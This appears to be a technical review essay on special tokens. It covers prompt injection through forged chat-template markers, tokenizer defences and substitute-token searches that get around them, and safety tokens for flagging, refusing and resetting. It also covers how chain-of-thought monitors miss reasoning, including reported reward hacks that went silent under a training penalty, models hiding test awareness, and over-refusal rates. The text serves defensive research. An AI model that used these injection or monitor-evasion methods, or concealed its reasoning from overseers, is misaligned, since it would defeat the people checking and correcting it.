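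A likely explanation is that reserved markers appear only at real message boundaries during this training, so the model can learn to treat the vector as a sign that a new message has started. This also fits the finding that switching the forged role from system to user changed the gap by at most 3 points on Llama and Qwen3-8B. On GLM-4.5, however, the gap was 25 points smaller for a forged user message.

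### Why an earlier study found no effect

Earlier in 2026, Deng and colleagues made a similar comparison on Qwen3-8B and concluded that special tokens didn't matter. When they split the markers into single characters, the probability of the attacker's tool call fell only from 100.00 to 99.99 percent.

*Same Bytes, Different Authority* reproduces this result on its own cases. The researchers selected cases where the forged template had succeeded and plain words had failed, supplied the opening of a tool call, and measured the probability of the attacker's tool among the available tools. Splitting the markers lowered this probability from 99.998 to 99.860 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 95.5 to 55.7 percent for Llama.

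The Qwen3-8B probabilities were all above 99 percent before the split, so they had almost no room to show a difference. When the model wrote its own replies, the same character-by-character split reduced attack success by 54 points. Supplying the start of the call also hides one way an attack can fail, because the model can no longer reply without calling a tool. The earlier measurement was accurate, but it measured something narrower than whether the attack would work.

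### Text that sounds like reasoning

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) seems to contradict these experiments. It argues that models identify who wrote a passage mainly by its style and largely ignore the role tags around it.

Their evidence comes from role probes, which try to read a token's role from the model's activations. Training them on ordinary conversations would not work, because text tagged as reasoning also sounds like reasoning, and a probe could learn either signal. The researchers avoided this as follows:

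1. They took neutral passages from web text and other training data, with no conversations or instructions.
2. They put each passage inside the tags of each role in turn: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool.
3. They recorded the activations for the passage, leaving out the tags themselves.
4. They trained the probe to predict the role from those activations.

Since the passages were the same for every role, the probe could learn only what the tags had changed. For a token t with activation hₜ, the researchers call the probe's probability of reasoning the token's "CoTness" (CoT is short for chain of thought):

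CoTness(t) = P(reasoning | hₜ)

The researchers then gave gpt-oss-20b a conversation about growing tomatoes. The model's own reasoning had an average CoTness of 85 percent with the correct tags and 83 percent with no tags. When they tagged the whole conversation as a user message, the reasoning's average CoTness was again 85 percent, and the probe gave the user role only 2 percent.

In a larger test with 200 conversations and four models, probes still classified user-written text as user text 76 to 88 percent of the time when it had tool tags. The probes have to choose among the roles they were trained on, and a single direction in the activations can respond to both tags and style even if the model distinguishes the two. The probes are therefore good evidence that the model's representations of tags and style overlap, but weaker evidence that the model can't distinguish them.

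Ye and colleagues also tested whether style affects behaviour. They added invented reasoning, written in the target model's style, to harmful requests, and the attack succeeded 61 percent of the time on average across six OpenAI models. When another model rewrote the same reasoning in ordinary prose, the success rate fell to 10 percent. A loss of persuasiveness is unlikely to explain the drop, because absurd reasoning in the right style worked about as well as plausible reasoning (60 and 63 percent). The models date from 2025, so the rates may not apply to their successors.

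Probe readings also predicted which attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate rose from 2 percent for the hidden commands that the probe scored lowest as user text to 70 percent for those it scored highest. The relationship held after the researchers controlled for the role stated in the surrounding text. Some of the commands used other model families' chat formats, and those that imitated a user message were among the highest-scoring. A marker can evidently affect a model that has no reserved id for it.

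### Whether the findings conflict

Ye and colleagues changed either the style of the text inside a message or the genuine tags around it, while *Same Bytes, Different Authority* kept the text fixed and changed the token ids of a forged boundary. Both results can be true if a reserved marker gives authority to the text after it, but a genuine marker can't remove authority from text that sounds like reasoning.

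The two studies also tested different sets of models. The probes covered two gpt-oss models, a Nemotron model and a Qwen3 model, but not Llama, GLM or Seed-OSS, where reserved ids mattered most. The clearest overlap is the Qwen3 family, where both studies found that the text had a large effect. Forged reasoning also succeeded on 92 percent of requests to GLM-4.6, a close relative of the GLM-4.5 model that reacted strongly to reserved ids. This suggests that one model family can be vulnerable to both forged reasoning and reserved ids.

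CoTness is a probe reading, not an attack success rate, so a CoTness of 85 percent doesn't mean the text has an 85 percent chance of controlling the model.

The measurements are compatible, but the broadest claims conflict. Llama-3.1's behaviour changed drastically when only the ids of a boundary changed, so Ye and colleagues' claim that role boundaries don't exist in the model's internal representations can't be true of that model. Even in their own data, tool tags lowered the user reading of user-written text in gpt-oss-20b from 99.7 to 87.6 percent. The rival explanation, the reserved vector, explains little of the attack on Qwen3-8B with thinking on.

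Yang and colleagues tested how a forged message boundary's appearance and its token ids each affect models. They put an instruction in a user message and measured how often five models obeyed it. Without any marker, the models obeyed 62.4 percent of the time. A forged boundary in ordinary tokens, which copied only the appearance, raised this by 30.4 points to 92.8 percent. Using reserved ids raised it by another 7.1 points to 99.9 percent.

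For Llama-3.1-8B, using the reserved ids raised the attack's success rate by only 0.3 points in this test, compared with 58 in the InjecAgent test. There was again little room for improvement, because the forged boundary succeeded against the undefended model 99.7 percent of the time without them. When the researchers added a sentence telling the model to treat the user's message as data, the attack succeeded 98.3 percent of the time with reserved ids and 50 percent without them.

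This test doesn't settle the question for gpt-oss-20b, the model Ye and colleagues studied most closely, because nearly every version of the attack succeeded on it. None of the three papers reports a more direct test, which would be to run role probes on identical text with and without reserved ids, in a model such as Llama where the ids clearly affect behaviour.

### What tokenizer defences cover

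The usual defence is an option in Hugging Face's tokenizers that encodes markers as ordinary text. It silently skips tokens that a model's configuration doesn't declare special, which often include those around tool calls, tool results and reasoning.

*Same Bytes, Different Authority* checked the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, which share 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of those configurations, used by 255 of the models, the option missed at least one tool or reasoning token that an attacker could insert. It missed none of these tokens in Llama-3.1 and gpt-oss, but six in Qwen3. Yang and colleagues counted any reserved token the template uses, and found that 56.6 percent of their 256 tokenizers were still open to insertion with the option on.

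The uncovered tokens are useful to an attacker. When forged tool results used only these tokens, having the reserved ids raised the attack's success rate by 9 to 20 points on the four models tested. These attacks were weaker than forged system messages, but tool results carry most of an agent's untrusted text. In Yang and colleagues' tests on Qwen3.8-27B, forged tool results succeeded 66.2 percent of the time with reserved ids and 14.5 percent without.

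A stricter defence encodes the template and the untrusted text separately. The template's markers become reserved ids directly, and the untrusted text goes through a copy of the tokenizer without the table of special strings. If E(t) is the set of ids that this copy can produce from a text t, and C is the set of reserved ids, the aim is

E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every text t

When input text is encoded separately from the special tokens, nothing an attacker types can become a reserved id. Yang and colleagues tried 16,415 altered markers. By default, 27.3 percent produced a reserved id, and 5.1 percent still did with Hugging Face's option. With separate encoding, none did, and prompts without markers produced the same tokens as before.

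Calling only the part of the tokenizer that splits words skips the steps that prepare the text, which loses leading spaces, some accents and all emoji. A developer could miss this because the plain markers they are likely to test still work. Kimi K2 needs an extra step because five of its tool tokens are in the ordinary vocabulary, where removing the table doesn't affect them.

Removing reserved ids can also help an attacker. In Yang and colleagues' main test, it raised the success rate of forged system messages from 46.9 to 68 percent on average, and from 25.7 to 90.9 percent on Llama-3.1-8B. Without the ids, the forged boundaries no longer separated the instruction from the message the model was answering, so the instruction stayed inside that message as ordinary text.

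Training a model to separate instructions from data can provide more protection. One such model, ASIDE, gives the two kinds of text different input vectors, and it resisted nearly every attack under either encoding. But its accuracy on ordinary tasks was 74.7 percent, compared with 86.1 percent for a similar model without the separation.

### Attackers who search for substitutes

The vector experiment suggests that an attacker could get around any tokenizer defence without using a reserved id, if an ordinary token's vector can have the same effect as a reserved one. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* tested this with 115 to 133 substitutes for each model's markers, none of which contained a reserved id. It selected the best substitute on one set of cases and measured it on another. The table shows attack success on direct-harm cases.

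| Model | No defence | Defence, six simple substitutes | Defence, full search | Share of the loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7% | 74.9% | 81.2% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.0% | 52.8% | 92.2% | 87% |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0% | 26.3% | 70.4% | 96% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 33.0% | 72.6% | 76% |

The last column shows what the search recovered as a fraction of what the defence had removed against the six simple substitutes. On every model except Qwen3-8B, the best substitute was an ordinary token with a vector close to the marker's. The search needed some cases to compare substitutes on, so it is harder than a single attempt against an unknown system. But trying about a hundred options takes little compute, and an attacker can do it on a private copy of an open model.

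Mistral AI states that users "will never inject" control tokens because the tokens exist only as ids. This is true of the procedure Mistral describes, in which software encodes the user's text separately and adds the control ids around it, but not of every program that runs a Mistral model. When Yang and colleagues tested Ministral-3-8B with standard tokenization, its tokenizer converted typed markers to reserved ids. An injected instruction succeeded 3 percent of the time with no marker and 100 percent of the time behind a forged message boundary. With separate encoding, the user could no longer inject the token, but text that looked like it still worked 67.2 percent of the time.

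## Tokens trained to signal harm, refusal or uncertainty

Most special tokens mark the structure of a conversation. Developers can also train a model to write special tokens that signal something about its reply, such as that the text has turned harmful or that the model lacks the information to answer. The serving software can then withhold the reply, discard part of it or send it to a check that uses more computation. Reading the signal takes almost no extra computation, because the model already computes the token's probability at each step.

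The table lists four designs from 2024 and early 2025.

| Token | When the model should write it | What the software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Red flag | When the reply is harmful or about to become so | Withhold the reply |
| Refusal | Just before a refusal | Adjust how often the model refuses |
| Reset | After an unsafe start | Discard everything before the token |
| "I don't know" | In place of a likely wrong answer | Treat the question as unanswered |

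### Flagging harmful text

Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, trained small Llama, Mistral and Phi models to flag their own harmful replies. They used a reserved token that each tokenizer already contained but the model didn't use. The training data paired harmful requests with harmful replies and added 5,000 ordinary requests. In each harmful reply, the researchers chose a random position i, usually an early one, and inserted the red flag there. Training then minimized

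L = 3 L_flag + D_after + 8 D_harmless

L_flag = −Σⱼ log p(red flag | request, reply before j), for j from k to i

The first term teaches the model to give the flag a high probability at every position from k to i. For the Llama and Mistral models, k was 16 tokens, which kept the model from basing the flag on the request alone. The other two terms penalize any change from the original model's predictions, after the flag and in harmless conversations. The flag therefore labels the text without changing what the model writes.

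A flag token helps against attacks that get past a refusal. If an attacker prefills an agreeable opening, a model that has learned only to refuse may carry on, but a flag can still appear later. Xhonneux and colleagues tested 159 harmful requests and counted a defence as successful if the model refused or the flag's probability passed a threshold. By this measure, the models withstood prefilled openings and up to 16 repeated attempts almost perfectly. The flag also worked in chats of up to about 2,000 tokens, although the training data contained only single exchanges.

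### Refusing and starting over

A model trained with refusal tokens writes a token before each reply that marks whether it will refuse. In the 2024 design, a version of Llama 3 8B writes either a "respond" token or one of five refusal tokens for different kinds of request, such as unsafe or incomplete ones. Developers can change the refusal rate without retraining by setting the probability a refusal token must reach before the model refuses.

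The token a model writes to signal that it will answer or refuse doesn't always match its reply. *From Refusal Tokens to Refusal Control* (Alagharu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a logit bias made the model write the "respond" token, and it refused anyway. Steering the model's activations at every new token worked better. It cut refusals of harmless requests from 17.1 to 3.4 percent on average and raised refusals of harmful ones from 65.2 to 79.4 percent. The system uses the most likely refusal token to select a type of refusal, and a separate probe determines whether to steer towards or away from that type.

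A reset token lets the model abandon a bad start. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, taught this in two stages:

1. They gave the model a request and the beginning of an unsafe reply, and trained it to continue with the reset token and a safe reply. They did not train it to write the unsafe beginning.
2. They used DPO, the method of training on pairs of replies that Giga used against leaked reasoning. One kind of pair favoured an unsafe start followed by a reset and a safe reply over the full unsafe reply. Another favoured a plain safe reply over one that reset needlessly and turned unsafe.

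The software returns only the text after the reset token. On 1,033 unsafe requests, 1.5 percent of Llama-3-8B's replies were unsafe with resets, compared with 5.2 percent after the same two stages without them. The second stage was essential because it raised the share of replies with a reset from 0.2 to 49.9 percent. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some of these resets discarded safe text. Users also waited about a second longer for the first useful word. A logit bias of −5 on the reset token removed most of this delay with little loss of safety, but a bias of −20 doubled the rate of unsafe replies.

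Discarding a whole reply is wasteful when only one sentence is the problem. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) describes a model that can go back to any point in the text, at a rate that can be adjusted separately for each safety policy. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the model writes one token for the type of violation and another for how far to go back.

### Admitting a lack of knowledge

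Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, trained an uncertainty token without any labelled questions. They continued ordinary training on about a billion tokens of text. Whenever the model's top prediction for the next token was wrong, they moved part of the training target from the correct token to the "I don't know" token. The part they moved was

λ = ½ × (1 − p(correct token) / p(most likely token))

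If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.2 and a wrong one 0.5, λ is 0.3, so the training target is 70 percent the correct token and 30 percent the "I don't know" token. When the top prediction is correct, λ is zero and an extra penalty discourages the "I don't know" token.

Cohen and colleagues report precision (the share of attempted answers that were correct) and recall (the share of all questions answered correctly). The table converts these into percentages of all questions for Mistral-7B. The confidence threshold rejects an answer if its first token had a low probability. Semantic entropy samples several answers and accepts one only if most agree in meaning.

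| Method | TriviaQA: right | TriviaQA: wrong | PopQA: right | PopQA: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.0 | 48.0 | 35.5 | 64.5 |
| Confidence threshold | 41.1 | 17.3 | 20.6 | 11.3 |
| Semantic entropy | 52.5 | 24.1 | 20.4 | 9.3 |
| "I don't know" token | 52.0 | 19.7 | 20.5 | 5.7 |

On TriviaQA, the token removed more than half of the wrong answers without removing any right ones. On PopQA, it removed over 90 percent of the wrong answers, but also 42 percent of the right ones. It performed only slightly better than semantic entropy, but semantic entropy needs several answers per question.

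Training failed on the two smallest models, with 70 and 160 million parameters. In longer texts the token was likely to appear somewhere, so the researchers ignored it when they tested summaries. Mistral-7B also expressed ignorance in ordinary words, such as "unknown", in 16 percent of 200 replies that lacked the correct answer. Software that looks only for the token would miss such wording.

### Setting a threshold

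A developer who has the model's scores doesn't have to wait for the sampler to pick the token. The software can record the token's probability pₜ at each step and flag the reply if

max pₜ ≥ τ

Xhonneux and colleagues set τ, the threshold on the red flag's probability, to 0.001 for two models and 0.01 for the third. If the red flag had a probability of 0.001 at each of 200 steps, the sampler would write it in 18 percent of replies, but a threshold of 0.001 would catch every reply. A logit bias can also make the signal more sensitive, but it inserts more flags into the text, while a threshold leaves the text unchanged.

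A lower threshold misses fewer harmful replies and raises more false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 replies are harmful, and that a developer gets these invented results:

| Threshold | Harmful replies flagged | Harmful replies missed | Harmless replies flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 80 | 20 | 50 | 62% |
| 0.001 | 95 | 5 | 495 | 16% |

The lower threshold catches 15 more harmful replies but raises 445 more false alarms, or about 30 for each extra catch. It is the better choice only if missing a harmful reply is at least 30 times as bad as a false alarm. As with the loop detector, a false alarm matters less if it only triggers a second check.

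Alagharu and colleagues chose their probe's threshold to maximize the share of harmful requests flagged minus the share of harmless ones flagged. In the example, the lower threshold scores higher on this measure, 0.90 to 0.79. But the measure doesn't account for how rare harmful replies are, so the chosen threshold can produce far more false alarms than a developer can handle.

Small test sets can also miss false alarms. Xhonneux and colleagues used 159 harmless requests. Even if none of them triggered a false alarm, the true rate on similar requests could still be nearly 2 percent. Long replies increase the risk of a false alarm, because each token is another chance to cross the threshold.

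Thresholds also work on tokens that mainly serve another purpose. *A2D* (2025) covers diffusion language models, which fill in blanks throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. It trains them to predict the end-of-sequence token wherever the text would be harmful. If that token's probability is high enough at the first step, the software stops the model before it writes anything. *Think Twice, Generate Once* (2025) needs no training. It prompts the model to judge its own partial reply and compares the probabilities of the words "harmful" and "harmless".

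### Unfamiliar requests and later fine-tuning

A trained signal is least reliable on inputs unlike its training data. The model with refusal tokens refused 20.5 percent of adversarially worded harmful requests, compared with 77.4 percent for Meta's own Llama 3 8B Instruct. The tokens may not be the cause of this gap, because Meta's model had much more safety training.

Zhang and colleagues tested the reset token against four attacks. The table shows how often each one obtained an unsafe reply from Llama-3-8B.

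| Attack | Without resets | With resets | Replies containing a reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled agreeable opening | 85.0% | 2.6% | 98.9% |
| GCG: an automated search for a suffix, often gibberish | 62.5% | 16.5% | 69.0% |
| The same kind of search, adapted to prevent resets | 73.0% | 21.0% | 36.5% |
| AutoDAN: long, readable prompts | 84.0% | 37.0% | 84.5% |

Resets helped against every attack, including the one designed to prevent them. AutoDAN was the most successful attack, and the researchers suggest that its prompts looked least like the training data. In the last row, the rates of unsafe replies and resets add up to 121.5 percent, so in at least 21.5 percent of cases the model reset and then wrote another unsafe reply. Returning a fixed refusal after every reset would prevent this, but would also produce more unhelpful replies.

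These tests assume that attackers can't put the reset token into the prompt or change its score. The experiments with typed markers showed that many tokenizers don't guarantee the first condition by default.

Fine-tuning is another threat, since some providers let customers train a hosted model on their own data. Xhonneux and colleagues simulated an attacker who removed a Llama model's safety training with about 100 harmful examples. To defend against this, they stored the red-flag training as a separate set of weight changes and added it to the model after the customer had finished. The model still flagged harmful text, although catching more of it also produced more false alarms. A version trained to write the flag only at the start of the reply did much worse. The added weights did little harm to legitimate fine-tuning. A model trained on school mathematics scored 61.0 percent without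 them and 62.2 percent with them.

This shows that a provider can restore the signal after fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that a signal already in the model would survive fine-tuning. The defence also works only while the provider controls the model, because anyone who has the weights can ignore the flag and read the harmful reply.

### A signal from the model being watched

All these tokens depend on the model's own assessment of the text, so whatever misleads the model may also stop it from emitting them. Xhonneux and colleagues argue that a built-in signal has the advantage of improving as the model does, for example by covering a rare language that a weaker classifier can't read. They also say that the red flag represents harmfulness itself, whereas a refusal token represents what the model is about to do. They present the red flag as an addition to other defences and expect it to fail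 on different inputs than a separate classifier would, but their baselines don't include such a classifier.

In one test, an attack removed the direction in the model's activations most closely tied to refusing. The flag still worked on the Llama model, but on the Mistral and Phi models the attack suppressed both refusals and flags. In those two models, the flag apparently relies on some of the same internal features as refusal.

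In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) compared several signals on 15 open models, using 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless requests with misleading wording. They set each threshold so that the signal flagged as many harmless requests as the model refused, typically 4.5 percent. The table gives the median across models.

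| Signal | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | 32% |
| Probability that the reply starts with a refusal word | 31% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier | 40% |
| Activations just before the reply | 44% |

The second signal is the closest to a refusal token, though it uses ordinary words such as "Sorry" and the models weren't specially trained for it. It added nothing to the refusals themselves. It caught 6 percent of the harmful requests that the models had apparently answered, while Llama Guard 3 caught 19 percent. Mishra and colleagues explain that when wording makes a model less likely to refuse, it also lowers any score tied to that decision.

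The activation signal did best overall, but it too followed each model's decision to refuse. Part of its lead came from refusals that the researchers' word search had counted as answers. In a sample of 135 responses it counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. The figures therefore overstate how much real harm each signal missed.

A separate classifier is not necessarily independent either. Zhang and colleagues used Llama Guard 2 both to select unsafe training examples and to grade the replies, so the reset model may have learned to miss the same unsafe content as the classifier, and the grades would not show it. By those grades, one reply from the reset model was safer than the better of two replies from the ordinary model. A provider that trusted the classifier could do better still by blocking every reply it flagged.

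*From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes a separate classifier that checks a reply token by token and stops the reply after rating k tokens as harmful. Raising k reduces false alarms but lets more harmful text through. Using the classifier means running a second model, but an attack that changes the language model's internal state doesn't directly change the classifier's.

Further training could also weaken a built-in signal, even without an attacker. If a developer rewards replies that raise no flag, the model can earn the reward by writing less harmful text or by lowering the flag's probability on the same text. The flag rate falls in both cases, so the developer would need another measure of harm to tell them apart.

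## What a monitor built on special tokens can and cannot see

A monitor can use special tokens to choose which text to read, to decide when to run, to measure how long the model reasoned, and to select the position at which it reads the model's activations. (A token trained as an alarm is itself the signal.) All four uses depend on the tokens appearing where the format specifies.

### Four uses and their failures

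The simplest use of special tokens is to select which text a monitor reads. A monitor that looks for bad intent in the reasoning span reads up to the end-of-thinking token and skips the rest, so it misses reasoning that ends up elsewhere. With thinking off, the span is empty by design and the model may reason in its reply. A parser can also put correctly marked reasoning in the wrong field. In both cases, the monitor gets a text that looks complete, so nothing triggers an error.

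A monitor that runs whenever a tool-call token appears can stop a request before the software carries it out. It misses a request written in another form, such as a plain code block. If the parser also misses the request, no tool runs and the harm is limited to a misleading log. The failure is dangerous when the agent program also extracts commands from ordinary text, because the command then runs without triggering the monitor.

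The number of tokens in the reasoning span is a rough measure of effort. A sudden drop could mean that the model needed less reasoning or that it reasoned outside the span. For example, when software cut QwQ-32B's reasoning short, total output fell much less than the counted reasoning. A monitor that logs both numbers would detect such a gap.

Probes need a fixed position because activations vary along the text, and a special token provides one in every reply. But a probe may become unreliable if the token's context changes after training. For example, a probe trained where the model wrote its own opening tag may later run where a template supplied the tag, or where an empty block follows it. The probe will still return a score, but its error rate in these new cases is unknown until someone tests it.

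### Why a low average proves little

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 replies are bad. A monitor reads only the reasoning span. It catches 90 percent of the bad replies whose telling text is in the span and none of the others. If a share s_b of the bad replies have their telling text outside the span, the number caught is

100 × 0.9 × (1 − s_b)

The table assumes that 1 percent of the good replies also put reasoning outside the span.

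| Bad replies that stray | All replies that stray | Bad replies caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.00% | 89 |
| 10% | 1.09% | 81 |
| 40% | 1.39% | 54 |
| 100% | 1.99% | 0 |

Between the first and third rows, the monitor's catches fall by more than a third, while the overall stray rate rises by 0.39 percentage points. Reliably detecting a rise that small would take more than 10,000 replies from each setup.

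More generally, if b is the share of replies that are bad and s_g is the stray rate among good replies, the overall rate is

s = b·s_b + (1 − b)·s_g

The second term can't be negative, so s_b can be as high as s/b. If 1 percent of replies are bad, an overall rate of 1 percent could mean that every bad reply strays. To be sure from the average alone that at most 10 percent of bad replies stray, a developer would need to show that the overall rate is 0.1 percent or less, which takes about 3,000 replies, none of which stray. Testing only bad replies reduces the number needed to about 30, again with none straying, but the result then applies only to bad behaviour like that in the test.

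The 40 percent figure is an assumption, because the leakage studies described earlier covered mathematics and customer service, not misconduct. But there is reason to expect bad replies to stray more often than average, since Giga's leaks clustered where the model had to make a decision.

The monitor's 90 percent catch rate could also be misleading. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to find errors in 237 written solutions to hard physics questions. They scored the models by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions flagged and the share of sound ones passed. Telling the models the correct final answer raised balanced accuracy from 0.637 to 0.796.

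Nearly all the improvement in finding errors came from solutions with a wrong final answer, where the share flagged rose by 30 percentage points. In the 24 solutions where flawed reasoning led to a correct answer, the share flagged changed by −8 points, with a 95 percent interval from −20 to +3. These 24 most closely match the case of an agent that produces an acceptable result by unacceptable means. A test that mixes both kinds of error, or gives the monitor information it won't have in use, could make the monitor look much better than it is.

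### What the reasoning contains that the answer omits

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) measured how much a monitor misses by reading only the answer. Twelve open-weight models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 replies, the model chose the wrong answer the hint suggested. Young then searched the reasoning and the answer for words related to the hint.

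| Where the words appear | Replies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

A monitor that read only the answers would find a mention in 33 percent of these replies, and one that read only the reasoning would find it in 88 percent. Reading both would find a mention in just 48 more replies than reading the reasoning alone. A monitor that reads only the reasoning span therefore misses little of this evidence when the boundary is in the right place, but it misses most of the evidence if a misplaced boundary leaves the reasoning unread.

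The reasoning-only share differed widely between models, at 19.6 percent for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7 percent for Step-3.5-Flash. None of gpt-oss-120b's 819 answers contained a hint word, although its reasoning did in 93 percent of cases. Models often cited the professor openly, but when the hint was an earlier answer, 72 percent of replies mentioned it only in the reasoning.

Keyword matching is a crude way to detect these mentions. Words such as "pattern", "source" and "evaluation" also occur in ordinary text, and reasoning has more chances to match because it is usually much longer than an answer. Keyword matching would also miss paraphrases. Some models may have chosen the hinted answer without being influenced by the hint, in which case the 11.8 percent includes replies that had no influence to report. The direction of the effect is still convincing, because reasoning-only mentions outnumbered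 answer-only mentions by about 120 to 1.

Some information in a model may never reach its text. According to Infobae's *Una IA que aprendió a hacer trampa* (2026), Anthropic built a tool that translates its Claude models' activations into words. The translations indicated that the model suspected it was being tested in 16 percent of behavioural tests and 26 percent of programming tests, but the model wrote this in less than 1 percent. The gap is good evidence that the text leaves something out, but the exact percentages are less reliable because such translations can be wrong or incomplete.

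### Decisions readable before the reasoning

If a model's outcome is already determined when it starts to reason, a monitor might not have to wait for the text. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested this in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* on Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and gpt-oss-20b. They gave the models thousands of harmful and harmless requests and used four classifiers to label each final answer as refusal or compliance. They then trained a probe to predict the label from the model's activation at the first token of its reasoning.

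The probe's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95, and its balanced accuracy was between 0.76 and 0.88. The first token's text had almost no predictive value, so the information was in the activation. Probes at earlier positions showed a weak signal through most of the request that rose sharply near the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

To see where a probe works best, Ri and colleagues compared the average activations of the refusal and compliance groups, μ_R and μ_C, at each point in the reasoning:

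J = |μ_R − μ_C|² / V

V is the variance within the groups. J was high at the first token, fell through the middle of the reasoning and rose again at the end. A monitor that reads activations at a fixed token therefore benefits from using one of these boundaries. If that boundary shifts by a few hundred tokens, the probe could land where the groups are hard to separate.

The written reasoning seldom changed the outcome. The researchers cut each reasoning text after its first 20 percent, generated eight final answers from that point, and calculated

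4q(1 − q)

where q is the share of refusals. This would average 0.875 if each answer were a fair coin toss. The measured values were below 0.2, which corresponds to roughly one answer in 17 differing from the rest. Switching thinking off altogether left the majority outcome unchanged for 70 to 97 percent of requests, depending on the model and the type of request.

The reasoning can still be useful to a monitor. In Young's data, the reasoning text often mentioned an influence that the answer omitted, and it can do so even if it has no effect on the decision. But Ri and colleagues' results weaken the assumption that a careful-sounding passage in the reasoning made the model more careful, since about 74 percent of the apparent changes of mind came when nearly all continuations already led to the same outcome.

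An early probe that predicts compliance does not necessarily predict harm, because a model should comply with most requests. In the example of 10,000 replies, even a probe that classified 88 percent of both bad and good replies correctly would flag 88 bad ones and 1,188 good ones. An agent may also decide to do something harmful only after a tool returns a result, and activations from the start of the session cannot reflect that decision.

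### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Training can change what a model writes between special tokens even when every token is in the right place. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

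The shortcuts were reward hacks, ways to get a high score without doing the task as intended. During training, hacking-related terms became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26 percent more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

If the number of hacks grew by the same 26 percent as the associated features, the number of silent hacks roughly quadrupled. Of every 100 hacks at the start, about 11 were silent and 89 were not. By the end there would have been 126, of which 46 were silent and 80 were not. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown an improvement while the behaviour got worse.

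In a comparable run without access to the model's thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's explanation that the penalty caused the decline, although the evidence comes from only two runs. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi quotes Google's resulting policy, which is to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal.

That policy depends on separating reasoning from the reply correctly. Training software can use the end-of-thinking token to withhold reasoning from a grader that should receive only the reply. If a model reasons in its reply, the grader receives that reasoning too, and may teach the model to stop writing it down. A parser that mislabels reasoning as part of the reply during training could have the same effect, even if no one decided to penalize reasoning.

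### Legibility and coverage

A developer can check for some of this deterioration by grading the reasoning itself. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann et al., 2025) proposes two scores from 0 to 4. Legibility measures whether a person can follow the reasoning in the language of the prompt. Coverage measures whether the reasoning contains every step that person would need to reach the same answer. Gibberish gets 0 for legibility, and reasoning with none of the necessary steps gets 0 for coverage. Wrong turns and extra length don't lower either score by themselves.

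The researchers use a language model as the grader and score only correct answers to hard questions. On easy questions, a model may not need the written steps, so their absence would mean little. If an answer is wrong, a low score could reflect either poor reasoning or poor reporting of it. As a check, they damaged good reasoning in various ways. Encoding the text lowered legibility, and deleting steps lowered coverage.

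Five models from 2025 averaged between 97.3 and 99.9 percent of the maximum score for legibility, and between 95.3 and 99.4 percent for coverage. Gpt-oss-120b's average coverage of 96.7 percent could mean that about 13 percent of its replies lacked a minor step, or that 3.3 percent contained no usable reasoning. A monitor would work well in the first case and badly in the second, so the distribution of scores matters more than the mean.

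Coverage could also help detect reasoning that happens outside the reasoning span. If a model solves a hard problem and its reasoning span has a coverage of 0, the steps must be in the reply, in a tool call or only in the activations. Reading the full output helps narrow down which, although a reply that explains its answer will contain many of the steps even if the model worked them out elsewhere.

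Neither score measures faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects the computation that produced the answer. A clear and complete argument can still be a justification written after the model had settled on its answer. Emmons and colleagues also state that the scores describe a model's ordinary behaviour and don't replace tests on models that try to evade monitoring.

### Five conditions for useful monitoring

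Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, place such scores in a wider framework. They argue that monitoring a model's reasoning works only if five conditions hold, and propose that developers publish one indicator for each condition, chosen from 21 candidates.

| Condition | Indicator | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning exists, and complex tasks require it | Outside experts' access to raw reasoning and details of the architecture | The model reasons in its activations instead |
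| People can read it | Legibility score | The language drifts or becomes compressed |
| It reflects the actual computation | Scores on faithfulness tests | The text justifies a decision already made |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | Share of harmful behaviour missed | The monitor is too weak |
| Reasoning adds to what the actions show | Difference in performance with and without it | The reasoning is too poor to help |

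Their audit of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind through mid-October 2026 found that none of them publishes all five indicators, though each indicator has appeared in at least one company's disclosures. The first condition is already in doubt. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was substantially less monitorable than earlier models and could do many more tasks without written reasoning, but released it anyway.

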